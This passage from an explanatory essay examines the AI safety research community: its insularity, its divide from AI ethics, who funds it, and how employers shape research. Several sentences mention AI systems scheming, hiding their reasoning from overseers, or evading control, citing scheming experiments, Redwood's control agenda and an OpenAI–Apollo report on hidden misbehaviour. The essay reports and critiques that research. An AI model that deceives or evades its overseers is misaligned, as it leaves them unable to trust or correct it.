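Selection also favours people the community already knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". This is a sensible way for a small team to save time, but if most teams do it, someone with good ideas and no friends in Berkeley or London will find it harder to get in.

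Newcomers also learn which careers the community admires. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that the community's culture values original research above building companies and coordinating people. According to the essay, 80,000 Hours gives more attention to researchers than to founders, and the founders it does interview are nearly always in research-heavy roles. Talented organisers may therefore try to become researchers even if they would be mediocre at it.

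MATS rejects enough applicants that researchers could test whether the programme changes its scholars' interests by comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. If, three years later, the scholars had moved towards their mentors' topics and the rejected applicants had not, it would be worth asking whether the scholars had changed their minds or had simply gained a skill and some contacts.

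### Is the community too closed?

Many academics have found the community off-putting. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers in the field often share offices, friends and homes with the people who fund them or work at the companies they study, according to Transformer, which warns that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth" as a result. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety.

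Safety researchers also often avoid the places where outsiders would check their work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote that safety researchers outside academia tended to give him three reasons for not publishing at machine learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

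Researchers in natural language processing, the study of computers and human language, complain that interpretability trainees rediscover methods that language researchers already have. This charge is more serious than unfriendliness because it means that insularity wastes work. Someone could measure the problem by asking specialists in language processing to look for earlier versions of the methods in a sample of interpretability papers, then doing the same for papers from other young fields.

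Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist who has worked at the British AI Security Institute, and his colleagues made another criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers reported striking moments, such as when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" after seeing a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was often copying signs his teacher had just made.

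Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see the same risks in work on scheming. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers, and that people sincerely worried about AI may read too much into a model's behaviour.

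A model that writes "I should hide this" in its reasoning is a bit like Washoe with the swan. A sceptic would want to know how many times the experimenters ran the test, whether their instructions had encouraged the model to hide things, and whether it would do so with nothing to gain. Outsiders can check some of this much more easily than they could with Nim, because anyone with access to the same model can repeat the experiment a thousand times with different instructions. They can't do this if the company withdraws the model or the experiment needs access that only its staff have.

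The community's speed is the easiest of its working habits to defend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. A warning about a model may be useless once the model's successor comes out. Peer review also doesn't always provide enough scrutiny to justify the wait, because overworked reviewers increasingly delegate the job to ChatGPT.

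Trust can make work possible as well as faster. People will share a half-finished idea or admit that an experiment failed if they don't expect colleagues to steal the idea or mock the failure. Ahmed found that people were looking for a place to discuss these subjects without stigma. Very few safety researchers would have worked on alignment in the 2000s if they had waited for approval from computer science departments, because most academics then thought it was a fringe subject.

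Zollman's models help explain why the defenders and the critics can both be right. Isolation from academia let the community keep working on a question that most experts had dismissed, much like a loosely connected group that keeps testing an unpopular treatment. But members are closely connected to one another, so a misleading result or a fashionable method can reach all of them at once. Isolation from outsiders therefore doesn't protect answers that the members themselves dislike.

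### Why the two camps have different priorities

While this community was forming, other researchers were studying harm that automated systems were already causing. Their field, usually called AI ethics, drew on philosophy, law and the social sciences as well as computer science. They study problems such as face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person, or hiring software that learns from past employees' CVs and marks down applicants unlike those employees. They have their own conferences, notably the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

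Narrow definitions of AI safety help keep it separate from AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote one from researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that puts the "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Biased hiring software falls outside that emphasis because the risk it poses is neither distant nor rare.

Safety researchers put catastrophe first because it could be irreversible. A company can, at least in principle, withdraw a biased program and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody could reverse human extinction or compensate for it. If even a small chance of extinction outweighs a large amount of ordinary harm, then reducing that chance slightly may be the best use of a career. This argument holds only if the chance isn't negligible and today's research can reduce it, and ethics researchers often doubt one or both of these premises.

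AI ethics researchers prioritise present harms partly because these have identifiable victims and better evidence. They also tend to see different causes than safety researchers do. A safety researcher might say that designers gave a system the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher might say that the system accurately learned an unjust pattern from society, and ask who chose the objective. Ahmed complains that the safety community leaves out some solutions, such as deciding not to use AI for a particular job.

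Roytburg and Miller identify an objection that each side makes to the other. Ethics researchers say that speculation about catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, many of whom are already marginalised. Whether this is true depends on what the safety researchers would otherwise be doing, since ethics loses someone who would have studied discrimination but not someone who would have been making chatbots faster. Safety researchers and engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a model. That is sometimes a fair complaint about a paper's recommendations, but a poor reason to ignore the harm the paper describes.

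Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science official, took a position between the camps in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They accepted that powerful AI could be dangerous and that technical work on safety was necessary, but argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count or whose values AI should follow. A system could be aligned in the narrow sense of perfectly obeying its owner and still help that owner oppress other people, so no amount of progress on that kind of alignment would solve the problem.

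### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues, including the main machine learning and language processing conferences. They kept papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. Only 609 papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between pure safety and pure ethics.

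Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp, compared with roughly half if people had chosen collaborators without regard to camp. That suggests a deep split, but 51 per cent of the same authors had mixed records. Both can be true because someone can write mostly with safety colleagues and still use a few ethics keywords.

The labelling itself creates some of the separation. People who write a paper together share its keywords, so someone with only safety papers can't have written any of these papers with someone who has only ethics papers. The cross-camp collaborations must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the nearer camp. They checked their result against chance by shuffling the labels among the authors, but this breaks the connection between co-authors' labels. The real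 network would therefore look more divided than the shuffled ones even if people chose co-authors without regard to camp. A fairer test would be to shuffle the labels among papers and then recalculate each author's label.

Roytburg and Miller also examined the chains of co-authors that link AI safety and AI ethics. They say in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of these links, but in their results they give the figure for authors, not papers.

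| | Real network | Labels shuffled among authors |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest cross-camp chains that involve the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest cross-camp chains that involve the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few prolific people link many of the others in this network, whichever two groups one compares. The best-connected 5 per cent would be almost as important if the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the camps fragile because removing the 100 best-connected authors breaks many of the chains between them, but the removal has much the same effect with shuffled labels.

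The last row of the table is better evidence of a gap, because safety and ethics researchers were less likely to be within five steps of each other than chance would predict. Among pairs of safety researchers, 23.6 per cent were within five steps, compared with only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be close to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers may be scattered across small groups rather than forming a single camp.

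The keywords are rough. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list, while "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list. Someone who explains loan decisions to rejected applicants could therefore count as a safety researcher, and someone who wants a treaty to prevent human extinction could count as an ethicist. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. The language model removed many of the irrelevant papers, and its choices about what to keep matched those of human judges more than 90 per cent of the time, but the keywords still determined which camp a paper belonged to.

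So the labels can show that people who write about one set of topics seldom co-author with people who write about another, but not what either group believes or whether anyone avoids the other side on purpose. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the community that Ahmed described publishes. It includes people who may never have heard of that community, such as someone who tests image classifiers on unfamiliar photographs. Researchers in two unrelated specialisms, such as machine translation and computer vision, might co-author just as rarely, and comparing their rate with that of safety and ethics researchers would show whether the separation between safety and ethics is unusual.

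### What each side accepts as evidence

Researchers who agree about a harm may still disagree about how to study it. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. They recruited mainly through the IASEAI conference. Respondents worked on technical, social, governance or philosophical questions, and 77 identified with more than one area.

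The survey asked about four risks, including people losing skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about how serious each one was, and rated both biased decisions and extinction as high risks. People who attend a conference meant to unite the fields are probably more open-minded than their colleagues. Still, their answers don't fit the idea that technical researchers care only about extinction and social researchers only about bias.

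The two groups differed more about methods. When a harm was serious and already happening, researchers who study AI's social effects rated human studies about 0.7 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests. Technical researchers also preferred human studies, but by only about 0.4 points. For a serious future harm, the model Bo and colleagues fitted to the answers implies that technical researchers had almost no preference. This is understandable, since researchers can't test human extinction in a trial. A group that worries mostly about future catastrophe will therefore tend to choose simulations and benchmarks, and may get less practice at working with people.

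Respondents in every discipline said they valued human research more than they practised it. They cited lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and participants. One interviewee designed a $300,000 study but lost the grant for it, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. With incentives like these, researchers could neglect human studies even if they all believed such studies were better.

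Some obstacles came from colleagues' beliefs. One student said their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve general intelligence, so the student included the questions they cared about in what looked like an ordinary AI thesis. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines. One social researcher said the opportunities for bridging at the conference "didn't quite work this year".

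### Shared problems or stricter rules

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, hope to bring the camps together by having researchers state openly where they disagree and work together on problems they share. They consider this more promising than trying to discredit the other side, refusing to discuss the disagreement, or attending the same conferences but sitting in separate sessions.

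To find such places, they compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations. One of the two authors read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. They found seven areas of overlap:

- explaining how AI systems work;
- specifying what a system should do;
- making benchmarks and results reliable;
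- governing AI;
- knowing where training data came from;
- coping with data unlike the training data;
- preventing malicious use.

Benchmarks are a promising area of common ground. Fairness and alignment researchers both have a problem if a model has already seen the test questions, and a method for detecting this would help both. Explanation is harder, because researchers in the two fields could use the word "interpretability" for work that has very little else in common. An ethics researcher may want a rejected applicant to learn what she could change, while a safety researcher may want to know which parts of a network produce a lie.

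Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two sets of papers became more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. This might mean that safety researchers are taking up ethical questions or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, that everyone now uses the same AI tools to write. The study may also have exaggerated the differences between the two sets, because it chose one by conference and the other by laboratory, and people send their work on fairness to fairness conferences.

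Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes changing how researchers support their claims, whatever problem they work on. He argues that ordinary AI research aims to show what a system can do on average, whereas safety research has to show what a system won't do even in the worst case. A 99.9 per cent success rate is excellent for a translation program, but not good enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases.

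His code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. They would keep a running list of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. They could withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details if they explained what they withheld and why.

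To support the case for the code, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed the limits of their results, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded every paper himself. He calculates that his finding of none is consistent with up to 28 per cent of alignment papers having independent checks. A paper also can't cite checks made after its publication, so some of the ten may have been checked since. He plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. It would need to include papers on AI ethics and ordinary machine learning to show whether alignment researchers check one another's work less than researchers in those fields do.

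Navaie's code would do more than work on shared problems to address the mistakes that Summerfield and colleagues fear, since a hostile team would soon ask whether a model's apparent scheming depended on the wording of its instructions. But the code would slow down a community that values speed, and Navaie admits that whoever adopts it first will be at a disadvantage. Working on shared problems is easier to try. An ethics researcher who joins a safety project on benchmarks may doubt an assumption that her new colleagues all accept, although she may be too polite or too junior to say so.

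## How far do funders and employers decide what gets studied?

An ethics researcher who wants to join a safety project on benchmarks needs somebody to pay for her time, and perhaps a company that will let her use its models. Funders and employers can affect what she works on regardless of her beliefs. Economists have measured how strongly funding influences what researchers study in other sciences, especially American biomedicine, where one government agency pays for much of the work and keeps detailed records. Records of spending on AI safety are much less complete and mostly leave out what AI companies spend on their own staff.

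### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own topics in its open competitions. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for topics it chooses, such as new technology for examining the microbes in the human body. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study.

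Myers first measured how close each request was to each scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm that compared the text of the request with the abstracts of the scientist's papers and gave extra weight to shared topics that are rare in the literature. He then looked at about 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a request, and found that the scientist applied in about one in 1,800.

A larger pot of money also attracts more competitors, which makes it less appealing to each applicant. To account for this, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying and added up the predictions to estimate how much competition each scientist expected. He could then hold expected competition constant while comparing the effect of money with the effect of similarity to a scientist's existing work. Depending on how he measured similarity, a typical difference in it (one standard deviation) affected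 the chance of applying about three to six times as much as a typical difference in the size of the pot. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The ratio between the two effects indicates how much more funding it takes to get scientists to change direction. In the abstract of his 2018 working paper, Myers estimated that a one-standard-deviation move takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year (reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *The elasticity of science*, 2018). These are expected amounts, calculated by multiplying the size of a grant by the chance of winning it. A 10 per cent chance of a $400,000 grant is worth $40,000, so the NIH could quadruple that value by offering $1.6 million or by raising the chance to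 40 per cent.

The move is small. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in the same animals. A project one standard deviation less similar would test a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, and the scientist would want about four times the expected funding to choose it instead.

NIH staff told Myers that they often write requests to fill gaps in what the agency supports. Scientists may have been avoiding some of those topics because they looked unpromising, so part of the price may compensate them for taking on a poor topic rather than for moving to a new one. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, and those requests may tend to be for topics where scientists already see good opportunities. The fourfold figure therefore depends on how well Myers separated the effect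 of distance from that of everything else that makes a topic unattractive.

Changing topic may also cost less in AI than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000 and may be little use for a different project. A researcher who moves from making language models more accurate to making them more honest can keep the same computers and most of the same code, though she would still have to learn a new literature and might not like the new topic as much. The amount of money it takes to get a virologist to change topic is therefore at best a rough guide to the amount it would take for an AI researcher.

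Paying scientists to change topics can be worthwhile even when it is expensive. In the published paper, Myers finds that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for it. But the change may not last. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, reports in its summary of the working paper that many researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended.

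Funders can also change a grant's size or length without naming a topic. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a representative sample of American professors what they would do with an unexpected grant, and randomly varied its amount and duration. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

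The professors were answering a hypothetical question, and people who receive a real grant may behave differently. Still, Myers and Tham conclude that the design of grants affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. This suggests that funders who want more work on a topic should look for people who already want to work on it, or who haven't yet settled on another.

### The penalty for moving

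Researchers who change topic risk their reputation as well as their time. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues measured this risk in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025). They calculated how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in each new paper with those cited in her recent work. The scale ran from no move, when she cited the same journals in the same proportions, to the largest possible move, when none of the journals overlapped.

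Across millions of papers, those furthest from their authors' earlier work were much less likely to be highly cited. About 2 per cent of them were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with about 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work. This disadvantage has grown over the past five decades, and it also appeared when researchers moved to work on COVID-19.

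Researchers may move because their old work was going badly, in which case their new papers might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues tried to address this by studying outside events, such as the pandemic, that gave people a reason to move however their work was going. An anonymous evaluator of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), raised concerns that the rewards of a move might take longer to arrive, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that the team had measured distance by journal instead of by field. Newcomers may also be cited less because readers don't know them, as in the model where news of a discovery travels faster from well-connected people.

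Whatever the cause, a researcher who expects the penalty for changing topics has a reason to stick with her current one even if she thinks another matters more. Students have little earlier work to move away from, so funders have a good reason to pay for fellowships and training programmes, which reach people before changing topics becomes difficult.

### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers may also stay out of a field because of who is already in it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It grouped papers on topics similar to each scientist's own into subfields, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

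After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. The co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the subfield's papers before the death, so within five years the outsiders had fully made up for the co-authors' decline. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

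Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that outsiders arrived in greater numbers where the star had held more power over grants or journals, as they should have if stars had been using that power to keep them out. Newcomers mainly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished star, which suggests that they had been reluctant to challenge such a person. But fewer came in where the star's surviving collaborators could limit access to grants or journals. Gatekeeping therefore seems to have had some effect, though mostly through these collaborators.

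NIH funding shifted along with the researchers. The number of awards supporting outsiders' papers rose by about 12 per cent, while the number supporting papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by about 23 per cent. The change had started with the scientist's death, but anyone who saw only those figures might conclude that the agency had redirected the subfield.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Training the most capable AI models resembles particle physics in this respect. Much AI safety research is closer to biomedicine, with small groups working on narrow topics. In that kind of research, a senior person's opinion could plausibly keep people out of a topic even if that person controls no money.

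### Who has paid for AI safety research

The most detailed public record of AI safety funding is a dataset published in July 2026. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, new organisations and important papers. Each row gives the year, the organisation or person responsible, the research direction, a source, and how confident the compiler was. The grants add up to about $764 million.

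The number of events in the dataset mostly reflects how thoroughly the compiler searched. Recent years are covered in much more detail, so a rise in events since 2024 isn't evidence that the field became more active. The dataset also doesn't record recipients consistently, which makes it difficult to trace money from a funder to an organisation and then to particular papers. The $764 million comes from only 79 entries, some of which are a donor's total for a year or a government's budget for several years.

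| Funder | Amount in the dataset | What the amount includes |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $176.8 million | Individual grants; its annual totals to 2024 add up to about $304.5 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159.0 million | Mostly the £100 million budget of the taskforce it grew out of |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144.0 million | Annual totals for 2020 to 2025 |
| ARIA, a British research agency | $74.0 million | The budget of one programme |
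| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million | A budget for five years |
| FTX Future Fund | $18.7 million | Grants to named AI safety recipients in 2022 |

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, dominated early funding for AI safety. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2021. But $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI, which brought Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was for general support, so it didn't commit OpenAI to a particular problem. It also helped a company that later did more than any other to speed up commercial AI, so a grant's label can be a poor guide to the work that follows.

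According to the dataset, annual funding from all sources for AI governance (work on laws, policies and institutions) rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. It had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, although the compiler attributes the boom to ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November that year. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to set up a policy centre at Georgetown University, well before most politicians were interested in the subject. This fits the idea that its staff acted on a belief about AI rather than on public demand.

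According to the dataset, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Its government entries add up to about $339 million, but three quarters of that is announced budgets, which governments may spend over several years or not at all. These budgets also cover salaries at institutes that test models, which is different from giving a university group a grant.

The dataset also leaves out much of what philanthropists have given recently. Open Philanthropy has said that it spent about $50 million on technical safety in 2024, but the dataset includes only about $28 million, based on the foundation's grants database. Transformer, which the foundation funds, reports that Open Philanthropy put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. That is more than the total of the foundation's itemised grants in the dataset across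 all years, although the category is broader than technical safety.

The foundation gave that $205 million on top of roughly $46 million in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $101 million from 2023 to 2025. Together, the two donors gave about $352 million in three years, slightly more than all the government money in the dataset. Some of the Fund's grants go to causes other than AI, so the fairest conclusion is that governments have roughly caught up.

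Before 2023, a researcher whose ideas did not appeal to Open Philanthropy had few other places to ask for a large grant. Governments may want different things, such as tests for cyberattacks, but they aren't fully independent of the foundation's views. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of a $20 million programme on safe machine learning at the US National Science Foundation, so applicants to that programme were still competing partly for the foundation's money.

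### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

If funders decide what gets studied, research should decline when a funder suddenly disappears. AI safety lost a funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund collapsed. The fund had awarded $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August, or about $32 million by the dataset's estimate that includes other AI safety grants. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised. Some recipients had to return money.

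The dataset contrasts the $18.7 million with a launch pledge of about $160 million, but at launch the fund said it hoped to give at least $100 million in 2022 and perhaps as much as $1 billion. The $160 million is roughly what it had committed by September to all its causes, including preventing pandemics. Most of the difference between the two figures is therefore money for other subjects, rather than money AI safety researchers expected and never received.

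New grants to Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, fell steeply in 2023, the same year it set out its research agenda on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to get around its overseers. The dataset records $10.7 million for Redwood from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund that July, but only $5.3 million in 2023, all from Open Philanthropy. The drop didn't prevent a new agenda, though Redwood may still have been spending money from earlier years.

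FTX's collapse is weak evidence of how much funding affects the field as a whole. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the number of AI safety papers roughly doubled the following year. Losing FTX's money might have greatly slowed that growth, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have grown otherwise. A better approach would compare people whose grants the fund had already paid with similar people who were still waiting for theirs. If those still waiting were much more likely to have left AI safety by 2024, the money was keeping people in the field.

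### Interpretability and the missing payrolls

The dataset suggests that researchers can take up a topic with very little grant money. It records only about $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The compiler calculated that interpretability had produced about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

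Much of this gap arises because the dataset counts grants but not what companies spend on their own researchers' salaries and computing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all employed interpretability researchers. Adding about $37 million to interpretability's recorded funding would bring its papers per dollar down to the field's average. As a hypothetical example, a company that employed 25 researchers at a full cost of $500,000 each per year would spend about that much in three years. A team of that size is not implausible for a large AI company.

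The comparison leaves out $50 million that the dataset records, which Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, raised from investors in 2025. The compiler sensibly kept investments apart from grants, because investors want a return. But the money still pays for interpretability research, and this one investment is bigger than the gap.

Grants for other purposes also support interpretability. Field-building, which includes training and fellowships, is the largest category in the dataset at $326 million, though that includes Britain's taskforce. Transformer reports that a small group of donors linked to effective altruism funds much of the training for new alignment researchers, including the MATS programme. If a MATS scholar spends her fellowship on interpretability, the donor has paid for interpretability research through a grant classed as field-building.

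Including company spending wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because companies also pay for other kinds of safety work, and counting that money would raise the field's average too. The number of interpretability papers is also uncertain, since removing the word "interpretability" from the search cut the count severalfold. The figure of 37 therefore shows mainly that public grants are a bad measure of what interpretability costs.

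Researchers disagree about who made mechanistic interpretability popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Grant records would show little of the leaders' influence, because they can hire people directly. Academics had their own reasons to join in. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described some of these in 2024, including that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

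Anthropic's leaders presumably paid for interpretability because they thought it would work. Neither a student who joined because Anthropic was hiring nor her professor needed to share that view.

### What employers control

An employer influences research more directly than a funder because it can assign people to projects. It also decides who can use its computers and models. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a good language model on a handful of graphics processors. Transformer estimates that training one of the most capable models in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

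Companies' control over access to their models affects research on some problems much more than others. A researcher can pay to use a commercial model and test whether it gives dangerous advice. To find out when a model learned to deceive people, she would need copies saved at different stages of training, which companies rarely release. To find out how it deceives them, she would need to examine its internal computations. She can do both with some open models, but those models might not behave the same way.

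David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics do, but the belief can still draw people into companies, where managers decide which teams get access. Pay also draws people there, since the average PhD student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

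Companies used to give some researchers a good deal of freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure and that there was room for research that had no obvious product. He suspected that it had since become harder to stay insulated.

### The rise and end of Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to protect one kind of research from commercial pressure. It announced a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use it to do much of the remaining work.

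OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to that point. The company expected to grow, which would reduce the team's share of the total. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold over the four years, that share would fall to 2 per cent. This was still a large amount of computing power for safety research, and it gave people who wanted to work on supervising very capable systems a strong reason to join.

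In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

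John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work, gave a much more favourable account. When he left for Anthropic that August, he said the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. He and Leike may have seen different parts of the company or had different standards. Leike was also writing about a specific allocation, while Schulman was describing general support.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and kept studying how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. This suggests that he chose the problem because of his beliefs and not just because of his employer. OpenAI also continued alignment research. In December 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. This has a more obvious use in current products than an automated alignment researcher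 did in 2023, but one example doesn't prove that OpenAI chose it for that reason.

The employer's decision probably mattered more for most of the team than for Leike, who was well known enough to take his agenda to a competitor. Junior researchers may have to join whichever group has a place for them and work on its problems.

### What a company lets its researchers say

A company can also discourage research by making the results hard to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts for anything that might reflect badly on the company. The employee said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right.

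He said this affected which projects people started, because a researcher who expected a refusal would ask, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" If he is right, reviewers influence the agenda even when they reject few papers, because their colleagues learn what to avoid. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

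This is thin evidence about a large company, and people who have left may be more critical than those who stayed. OpenAI has published some unflattering findings, such as its September 2025 report with Apollo Research that special training had greatly reduced its models' hidden misbehaviour but had not eliminated it. Companies also have good reasons to review papers, which could reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model.

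Following researchers who leave a company for a university or a non-profit could help show whether companies' publication review discourages work on some risks. If many of them soon start publishing on risks they had never written about at the company, while those who move between companies don't, publication review would be a likely reason. This would be more informative than counting rejected papers, which would miss the projects that nobody began.

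What safety researchers may say became a much more public question on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

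The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluation group, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

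Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to raise a genuine safety concern, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed, and how the company had treated similar breaches by product staff.

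The effect on research depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who was right. If they think the three lost their jobs for talking to METR, they may choose topics that don't require such conversations, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new arrangements for outside evaluators within six weeks of the dismissals. On 15 October, Anthropic (2026) said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees have. In mid-November, OpenAI (2026) published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations, including Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

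| Arrangement | Access | What the evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto; it can require narrow redactions |
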